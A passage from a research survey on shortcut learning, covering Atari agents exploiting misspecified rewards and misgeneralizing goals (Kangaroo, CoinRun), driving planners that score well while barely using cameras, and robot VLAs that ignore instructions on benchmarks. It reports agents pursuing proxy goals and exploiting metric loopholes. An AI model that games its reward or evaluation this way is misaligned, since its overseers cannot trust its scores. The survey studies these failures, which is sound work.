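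In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, reset it to zero every few steps, held it fixed or made it count down. Each change altered the agent's play, typically by making it die earlier, and the agent did worst when the numbers jumped around. So the agent was using the score, perhaps to keep track of where it was in the game. Yet the highlighting of the score changed over time in nearly the same way in every version, however much the agent's play suffered.

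They also tested whether enemies become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's saliency had little relation to its distance, and moving enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect.

A saliency map can show that altering a region in a particular way changes the network's output in a particular frame. This is enough to expose an unexpected cue, like the hint pixels. The map doesn't show what information the network uses from the region or whether the score depends on it.

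### Kangaroo and the wrong reward

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. She can also earn points by punching the monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching earns more in total than the rescue, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

In Kangaroo, the reward itself needs fixing. It doesn't in Pong, where an agent that tracks the ball wins as many points as one that tracks the opponent. Even an agent that correctly interpreted everything on the Kangaroo screen would still be rewarded for staying to fight. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a bonus for moving along each floor towards the joey and for climbing. With that bonus, their agents completed the level in every evaluation. Neither the deep agents nor the object-based agents without the bonus completed it.

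The scores complicate this explanation. The agents with the bonus also averaged more points, at 4,050, compared with 2,777 for those without it and 790 for the deep agents. At this stage of training, climbing towards the joey scored more points than what the other agents had learned to do, so their failure was partly a failure of training.

But these agents had trained for only 20 million frames. Blüml and colleagues trained agents for 200 million frames with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and those agents scored 13,525. The researchers describe agents in this game as prioritizing killing enemies over rescuing the joey. When they removed the monkeys and the coconuts the monkeys throw, making the way up safe, the score fell to 0. This supports the view that the reward encourages fighting. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also trained the agents with the bonus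 for 200 million frames.

### CoinRun and the coin that was always at the end

Unlike the misleading cue in Pong, which was part of the game's code, the one in CoinRun came from the choice of training levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this simple platform game to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level. The agent starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

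In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually passing the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

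An agent that only runs right will still hit many coins, so the share it collects needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues instead estimated how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents missed the real coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence on their moves.

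Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more of them helped further. When the coin is always at the end, an agent that runs right earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin, so training doesn't favor either. Moving the coin in 2% of 100,000 levels creates 2,000 levels in which running right can miss the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate team repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

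A little variety helped less in another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks, in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though this no longer reliably led it to the cheese.

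In a third task, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

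### What the CoinRun networks contained

The agents in these experiments had two outputs, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that predicts future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

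The researchers then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's value prediction peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. If the actor had learned to seek that spot, it would have stopped there, but it went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

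Researchers who examined a different network, trained for much longer on the original version of CoinRun, found a feature that responded strongly to coins and contributed to the network's predictions of reward. At one point, the network apparently misidentified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the networks and their training differed. It also doesn't establish that the coin feature controlled the agent's moves.

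The same researchers did establish this kind of control for one hazard, the buzzsaws. When they removed the feature that detected buzzsaws, the share of levels that the agent failed because of them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.2%, so the network must also have had other ways of detecting them. The researchers did not report removing the coin feature, which would have tested whether that feature guided the agent.

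Training on varied levels prevented memorisation. Agents trained on 100 levels completed only 62–64% of new ones, while those trained on 100,000 completed about 99%. But the coin was at the end of every level, so even a near-perfect score on new levels couldn't show whether an agent was seeking the coin.

### A wrong goal or a loss of skill

An agent that runs past the coin has failed in a different way from one that falls into the first pit. Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to separate the two. For a path τ that an agent takes, they compute two probabilities:

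p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum runs over possible goals R and gives the chance that something pursuing one of them would take that path. The second runs over simple rules d that map what the agent sees to a move. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone watches the agent. Under this definition, a failure is goal misgeneralization if the reward is low but p_agent is larger than p_device.

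The researchers checked the definition on artificial paths in a small grid. When the goal moved but the path still led to its old location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 for the goal-seeking explanation and 30 for the simple rules (lower means more likely). For a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69, so the simple rules fitted slightly better. The method needs a list of all plausible goals, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

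Goal misgeneralization is different from a wrong reward. An agent that punches monkeys in Kangaroo scores well on the reward it was given, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores badly. The CoinRun training levels still created a misspecified incentive, since running right was enough to collect the reward in all of them. Changing those levels fixed the behaviour without changing the reward.

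### Making Atari games easier

Blüml and colleagues tested how common such failures are across Atari games. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory to change a game while it runs. They mostly made games easier or changed only their appearance, because a drop in performance on a harder game might just reflect the added difficulty.

They tested six deep learning algorithms (DQN, MDQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA) on 17 games with 32 variations, although C51 was available for only 12 of the games. All the agents had trained only on the original games, with sticky actions. The table gives some scores before and after each change, averaged over the middle half of the results.

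| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks turned red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
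| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Scores fell sharply in most of the variations, but DQN and IMPALA did much better in Star Gunner when the enemies stayed still. PPO lost most of its score in that variation. IMPALA was the most robust of the six agents overall and still averaged above expert human level on the changed games, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games in which Blüml and colleagues compared agents with human players.

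The paper suggests that IMPALA's advantage may come from how it collects and corrects its training data. IMPALA's larger network could also be responsible. The paper can't separate these explanations, partly because it describes the network used for PPO both as the standard small one and as similar to IMPALA's.

Colour changes barely affected agents that work with named objects instead of pixels. Those with decision trees, of the kind Delfosse and colleagues built, lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents did much worse in most of the games where the change affected gameplay.

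Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to compare with the agents, with at least eight players for each of the 15 games. The paper gives the total as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the changed version for 15. The players' performance rose on the changed version in 13 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change altered the maze. The agents' performance fell considerably more than the humans' in that game.

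The comparison favours the humans in two ways. They always played the changed version last, so they had more practice by then, and they could go on learning during those 15 minutes. The agents' networks stayed fixed. Blüml and colleagues also measured each player's change as a share of their own original performance:

change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|,

where M is the player's score and R is the score of random play. A beginner with a low original score can double it fairly easily, whereas an agent already near the maximum cannot. These points weaken the claim that humans adapt far better, but they don't explain why an agent that wins at Pong should start losing when its opponent stands still.

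Human players did better at Kangaroo without the monkeys, so there were still plenty of points to earn. This helps in interpreting the agents' scores, because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, which might lower even a sensible agent's score.

A large drop in score is not enough to identify a shortcut. The PPO agents saw Breakout in greyscale, so turning the paddle and ball red changed their brightness. An agent that had been tracking the ball would still score badly if it could no longer recognise it. In Pong, the decision tree had given reason before the test to suspect that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle. Keeping that paddle still broke its link to the ball without changing how anything on the screen looked. Most of the other variations were not based on such a hypothesis, so their scores show that the agents are fragile but not what they had relied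 on.

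## Driving planners that barely use their cameras

Planners for self-driving cars often have a shortcut that requires no images. A car travelling at 30 km/h will probably be travelling at about the same speed a second later, so a planner given the car's speed can use it to predict most of a recorded drive.

### Scoring a planner against a recording

Much of the research uses nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore. At each moment, the planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. This is *open-loop evaluation*, because the planner's choices never move the car. Each prediction starts from where the human driver actually was, so mistakes can't build up. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the planner drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its choices affect what happens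 next.

Researchers usually report two open-loop scores. The *L2 error* is the average straight-line distance, in metres, between the car's predicted and actual positions. The *collision rate* is how often a box the size of the car, moved along the predicted path, overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

Many planners also receive *ego status*, the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turning, together with a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. In nuScenes, the command comes from the recording. It is "left" or "right" if the driver moved more than two metres to that side over the next three seconds, so it partly reveals the path the planner has to predict.

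### A planner with no cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that had no images or laser scans. Its input was 21 numbers giving the ego status and the car's position and heading in the past four frames. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras. Its collision rate was slightly worse than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and presented the result as a criticism of the benchmark.

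The comparison was flawed because the past path came from the human driver. On the road, a planner's past path would result from its own earlier choices, including the bad ones. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued that this input could leak the answer and that the rival planners didn't use it, although Zhai and colleagues' table lists VAD as using it. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a version without the past path, called Ego-MLP, and scored every planner with the same code.

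| Planner | L2 error | Collision rate | Curb collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| BEV-Planner++, cameras and ego status | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Continue straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
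| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

Ego-MLP did as well as the best camera-based planners on the two usual scores. Without ego status, VAD had a larger L2 error than a rule that continues straight at the current speed. Li and colleagues built a deliberately simple planner, BEV-Planner++, for comparison. It matched VAD without any training on where objects or lanes were, which suggests that VAD's more elaborate design wasn't the reason for its score.

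Ego status was difficult to remove completely. The released VAD model that leaves it out of the planning step has an error of 0.72 m. However, an earlier component that turns the images into an overhead view also takes in the car's motion. When Li and colleagues removed ego status there too, the error rose to 1.25 m.

### Blank images and false speeds

Ego-MLP is a baseline that gets no camera input, so its score doesn't show what VAD does with its cameras. To find out, Li and colleagues changed one input at a time in the version of VAD that receives ego status.

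| Change to VAD's input | L2 error | Collision rate | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 36.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 45.5 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects or lanes, but its average error grew by only 9 cm. It did make some use of the images, since its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% without them.

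The false speeds are harder to interpret. A slower car should plan a shorter path, so sensitivity to speed isn't necessarily a fault. But the error at zero speed was almost exactly twice the error at half speed, as one would expect from a planner that mostly multiplies speed by time. VAD showed this pattern even though the images were unchanged and it still detected objects as well as before.

VAD can learn to rely on images when it has no easier input. In the version without ego status, blanking the images raised the L2 error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m and the collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. So the network's design doesn't explain why the version with ego status barely used its cameras.

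### Straight roads and missing curbs

One reason is that most of the data is straight driving, where holding the current speed and direction is usually enough. Li and colleagues found that straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes. In the test set, the share is 87%.

Also training a camera-only version of the simple planner to recognise the road map cut its collision rate on turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, but raised it on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns are only 13% of the test, so the overall collision rate got worse. The average L2 error also rose, from 0.55 m to 0.96 m. A researcher choosing between the two versions by these overall scores would have rejected the one that was better at turning.

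The scores are another reason, because neither measures whether the car stays on the road. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the *curb collision rate*, the rate at which predicted paths hit a road boundary. On this measure, UniAD without ego status rises from sixth of the seven planners in the first table to second, Ego-MLP drops from joint first to fourth, and continuing straight comes last by a wide margin.

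It also exposed a problem with the ordinary collision rate. UniAD's usual final step, which moves its path away from other road users, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised curb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%, so the planner was avoiding cars by going off the road. The ordinary rate is also imprecise. Zhai and colleagues found that the usual code, which divides the ground into half-metre squares, counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions.

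The new measure has its own loophole, since a car that doesn't move can't hit a curb. When Li and colleagues told VAD that its speed was zero, its curb collision rate fell to 1.23%, lower than that of any planner in the first table. Averages can also hide large changes. Blanking the images of VAD without ego status left its overall rate at 3.8%, but the rate on turns rose from 9.1% to 17.6%, while the rate on straight roads fell from 3.1% to 1.7%. (The paper's table has these two headings the wrong way round, but its text and the overall average make clear which is which.)

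### Copying the previous action

Researchers had already found that an imitation learner that predicts an expert's actions more accurately can drive worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the recorded braking from the light, but when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never start braking. This is *causal confusion*, where a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as a reason for it.

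In their notation, a recording shows p(Aₜ | Xₜ), the chance of the expert's action A at time t given the observation X. The previous action influences both X and A, so they can be correlated even where X is not the reason for A. A robust policy needs p(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), the chance of that action if someone set the observation by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make the driver brake.

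To test this, de Haan and colleagues printed a symbol for the expert's previous move on the screen in Pong. Policies trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than policies trained without it, but scored lower when they played the game. They also cite a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's past path predicted the expert better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied a lot.

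Learning to repeat the last action is usually called the *copycat problem*. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. Open-loop evaluation detects it poorly because the previous action in a recording is always the expert's, and repeating it is usually a good choice.

The nuScenes results, however, only partly fit the pattern of causal confusion. Unlike the brake light, a car's speed limits where it can be in three seconds. A good planner should therefore use speed, but it may then learn little else.

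De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs,

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where G is a list of ones and zeros that switches each input on or off. They then look for the best subset by letting the policy act and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. A fixed set of recordings allows neither. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved, and notes that some researchers blame it on the policy reaching situations that the expert never did.

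### Letting the planner drive

Planners without cameras do much worse in closed-loop tests. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator, Zhai and colleagues' network successfully completed 1% of its routes, compared with 47% for UniAD. Its open-loop error on the same benchmark was also much larger, at 8.36 m against UniAD's 1.08 m. More varied driving was therefore enough to reveal the network's weakness even in an open-loop test.

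*NAVSIM* (2024) takes a middle course. It uses real recordings but discards scenes in which a car that simply holds its speed and heading would do well, which cuts that rule's average score from 79% to 22%. It also takes the navigation command from the road map instead of from the driver's future path. The planner sees the scene once and commits to a four-second path, and a simulator then moves the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

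NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC and DAC are normally 1. NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC falls to 0 if the car leaves the road. The other terms measure progress, the safety margin to other vehicles, and comfort.

On NAVSIM, a network given only the car's own state (ego status) scores 66.4 out of 100, while DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, scores 93.7. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that leaving out ego status lowered another recent planner's score by only 0.6 points. NAVSIM therefore seems to have largely removed the speed shortcut.

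But it still doesn't require planners to see the traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced DrivoR's view of the scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These could show the road layout and whether the place was usually busy, but not where any car was at that moment. After some retraining, the planner scored 91.1. With neither cameras nor memories, DrivoR scored 72.9. Without seeing the current traffic, a planner could therefore get about 18 of the 21 points that the cameras seemed to add.

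Löwens and colleagues suggest two explanations. The planner with memories drove more cautiously, which avoids many collisions within four seconds and reduces progress only a little. The ego status also often showed that the car was already braking, so the planner only had to keep braking. The same replacement reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the planner receives new images as it drives.

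Bench2Drive is now the most widely used closed-loop benchmark, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). It has 220 short simulated routes, with situations such as merging and emergency braking. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026).

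Results collected in *MAPLE* (2026) show that open-loop error can be a weak guide to driving score. On Bench2Drive, ThinkTwice has a much lower open-loop error than TCP-traj (0.95 m against 1.70 m) but only a slightly higher driving score (62.4 against 59.9). Open-loop error is still somewhat informative, since HiP-AD does much better than both on each measure, with 0.69 m and 86.8.

A planner can exploit closed-loop scores too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97.

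### Driving models that include language

Many newer planners are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and often write out their reasoning before producing a path. Researchers still compare them on nuScenes, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows.

Some of these models plan almost as well without camera images. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model with different inputs and tested them on nuPlan, a larger collection of recorded drives.

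| Training inputs and output | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text about the car's state, past path and route, with written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same text, but no images or written reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images with written reasoning, but none of that text | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The blind version matched the full one even in the closed-loop test. This test was less demanding than Bench2Drive because the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the planner did. A closed-loop test therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner needs its cameras to score well. Song and colleagues also gave the full model images of a contradictory scene, and neither of its scores fell by more than 0.2 points.

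In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), He, Lu and colleagues removed the images from another model, Impromptu-VLA. Its nuScenes error rose only from 0.311 m to 0.333 m, while its score in a closed-loop safety test fell by 14.6%. This suggests that the images matter more when the model has to drive, but the evidence is weak. The model crashed in 76.6% of the closed-loop scenarios even with its images, so it had little skill to lose. Shuffling blocks of the encoded image raised its score by 8%, which suggests that differences of this size may be partly noise.

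Other VLAs do respond to their cameras. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that blanking the cameras of four models moved their planned paths by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. These figures measure how far the paths moved, not whether they got worse. Changing the models' written reasoning had at most about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

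One of those four models, Alpamayo-1.5, has also had the most detailed test of whether it uses its camera input. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A linear probe on the model's visual features distinguished the two almost perfectly, but 58.1% of the paths the model planned in the scenes with an obstacle ran into it.

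Cercola and colleagues then removed one input at a time in real scenes. Removing the car's recent motion history changed the planned travel distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The difference mostly disappeared for steering. Some of the effect on distance is expected, since a planner needs the car's speed to predict how far it will travel.

The closed-loop test is more convincing. In 24 simulated scenes, the car in front stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. The model drove about 2 m/s slower than it did in the same scenes when the other car kept moving, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. The researchers then fed the obstacle's exact position into the step that generates the path, without changing the network's weights, and the collisions stopped. So the network could produce a path that braked in time. It also contained information about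 the obstacle, but that information had too little influence on its speed.

Senna, a model that chooses driving decisions in words, often described the stopped vehicle, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without the vehicle there. Robot arms can similarly ignore the instruction they were given.

Human drivers rarely keep approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes where this happens, so a planner that fails to brake for such an obstacle would lose almost nothing on that benchmark.

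## Robot arms that do the familiar task whatever they are told

A robot arm's policy can often do without its written instruction because the camera image is enough to identify the task, whereas a driving planner can score well while barely using its cameras.

Most of the policies in this section are VLAs that output small movements of an arm and its gripper. Developers usually start from a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, each labelled with an instruction. They hope the robot will then follow instructions that were not in the demonstrations.

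### A benchmark where the scene gives away the task

Researchers mostly compare these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single arm with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. Its four commonly used suites have ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which object to pick up, LIBERO-Goal varies what the arm has to do, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with several stages. Each task comes with an instruction and an automatic check for success.

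In LIBERO-Object, every instruction follows the pattern "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Each of the ten scenes contains six objects, but only one is the target in training, so a policy that recognises the scene doesn't need the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, one arrangement of objects serves several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove.

The standard test keeps this link between scene and task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly to notice. Many policies score above 90% on this test.

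### Changing the scene or the instruction

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
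| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |

Scores near 95% could fall below 30% after changes that Fei and colleagues call modest, though some put the camera up to twice as far from the scene. Blacking out every image cut success to nearly zero, so the policies did use their cameras.

Rewording the instruction reduced success less than most of the other changes did. A policy might cope with new wording because it understands language well, or because it isn't using the instruction. To test which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed.

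They report a large drop only on LIBERO-Long, which is odd. In LIBERO-Goal, a policy with no instruction shouldn't be able to tell which of several tasks to do, and later experiments with other policies found by far the largest losses there.

They then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the recordings showed that the robot still tended to go for the original object. The blank instruction had shown that OpenVLA-OFT could do the familiar task without being told to, and this test showed that telling it to do something else made little difference to what it did.

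### Stray text in the evaluation code

A year later, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *La-JEPA*, described a fault in the evaluator released with LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered tasks. The evaluator took each instruction from a file name that also contained the alteration's settings, so in 8,493 tasks the policy received the usual instruction with stray text, such as "light 1", at the end. The other 1,537 tasks, which test reworded instructions, were unaffected.

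Correcting the text raised the policy Fast-WAM's score from 51.5% to 70.8%. The score of π0.5, a successor to π0, rose only from 84.3% to 85.7%, and that of another policy, NowWAM, stayed at 86.2%.

Because of the fault, most of the tasks meant to test cameras, lighting or layout changed two things at once, so rankings based on the released code partly reflect how well each policy copes with stray text. Clémente and colleagues did not rerun the ten policies in the original comparison, so nobody knows exactly how much those figures would change. But the largest correction they found was 19 points, whereas π0 lost 88 points when the arm started in another pose, so stray text is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

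The fault weakens the findings about language even less. A blank instruction contains no stray text, and a few stray words wouldn't explain why a robot told to fetch tomato sauce fetches soup instead. Other researchers have found the same behaviour in separate experiments.

The corrected scores also don't show which policies follow instructions. NowWAM may have ignored all the text, or it may have used the instruction and ignored only the stray words.

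### Reaching for an object that isn't there

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs that policies were replaying movements from training. In one example, they told the robot to put the salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, it closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". The researchers don't report how often each of these happened.

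OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the target object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at roughly 0.4 (the paper doesn't define the unit). In the full benchmark, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero when objects changed places or the task changed. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on LIBERO-Goal with the objects moved.

The failures with moved objects suggest that the policy had learned where the object usually is and made too little use of the image to find it. They are not evidence that a policy ignores language, because the instruction was still correct, and a policy could interpret it perfectly and then reach for the wrong spot.

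### Asking for another object in the same scene

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful version of the swap test. They kept the scene and the robot's starting pose fixed and named each of the other objects in turn. Every object was visible, within reach, and a target somewhere in the training data.

They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They recorded which object the robot went for and whether it completed the task with that object.

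| Setting and policy | Went for requested object | Completed task with it | Went for original object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object, Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
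| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A robot that picked one of the six objects at random would go for the requested one about 17% of the time, so all of these policies did worse than chance.

Recording which object the robot headed for helps to rule out the possibility that it understood the request but lacked the skill to carry it out. Picking up the milk from an unfamiliar position might be too hard for these policies, as the tests with moved objects suggest, but a robot that understood the request should still have headed for the milk. These robots usually headed for the ketchup, or whichever object had been paired with the scene in training. Behaviour alone can't show whether the network registered the new name, so testing that requires probes.

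### Sensitive to the words but not following them

The instruction still affects what the robot does. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with random sentences, such as a remark that some object is resting next to another, and scored the robot on the original task. On LIBERO-Object, where the scene already identifies the task, π0.5 still fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, even though a valid request for another object rarely redirected it. Similarly, stray text lowered Fast-WAM's score by 19 points on LIBERO-Plus, yet it almost never went for the object it was asked for.

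Measuring how much the instruction helps requires a blind baseline, a policy trained without instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained such a VLA on all four LIBERO suites and compared it with one trained normally. Their results are in the table, beside the random-sentence results for π0.5.

| Suite | π0.5, correct instruction | π0.5, random sentence | Lian's VLA, trained with instructions | Lian's VLA, trained without |
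|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 66.4% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.2% | 64.9% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.4% | 78.6% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 11.7% | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On LIBERO-Object, the policy trained without instructions did slightly better than the one trained with them. π0.5 therefore seems to depend on its text needlessly on that suite, although the two experiments used different models. Random sentences probably lower performance there only because they are unfamiliar.

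A policy needs the instruction to do well on LIBERO-Goal. The other three policies that Jiang and colleagues tested also fell to between 4% and 12% when given random sentences. The blind policy scored 9.8%, about what a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced only the nouns, which lowered π0.5 to 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal and barely affected it on the other suites. This is weaker evidence because their list of replaceable nouns leaves out words such as "ketchup", "milk" and "stove", so some instructions kept the word that mattered most.

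### Why the training data permits this

Suppose *v* is the image, *l* the instruction and *a* the demonstrator's action. If training scores a policy by the probability it gives to the demonstrator's actions, the lowest average loss it can reach from the image alone is H(a|v). With the instruction as well, it is H(a|v,l). The difference is how much the instruction can improve the policy's predictions:

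H(a|v) − H(a|v,l) = I(a;l|v).

This is the mutual information between action and instruction once the image is known. It is the same in both directions, so Lian and colleagues write it in terms of the instruction:

I(a;l|v) = H(l|v) − H(l|a,v) ≤ H(l|v).

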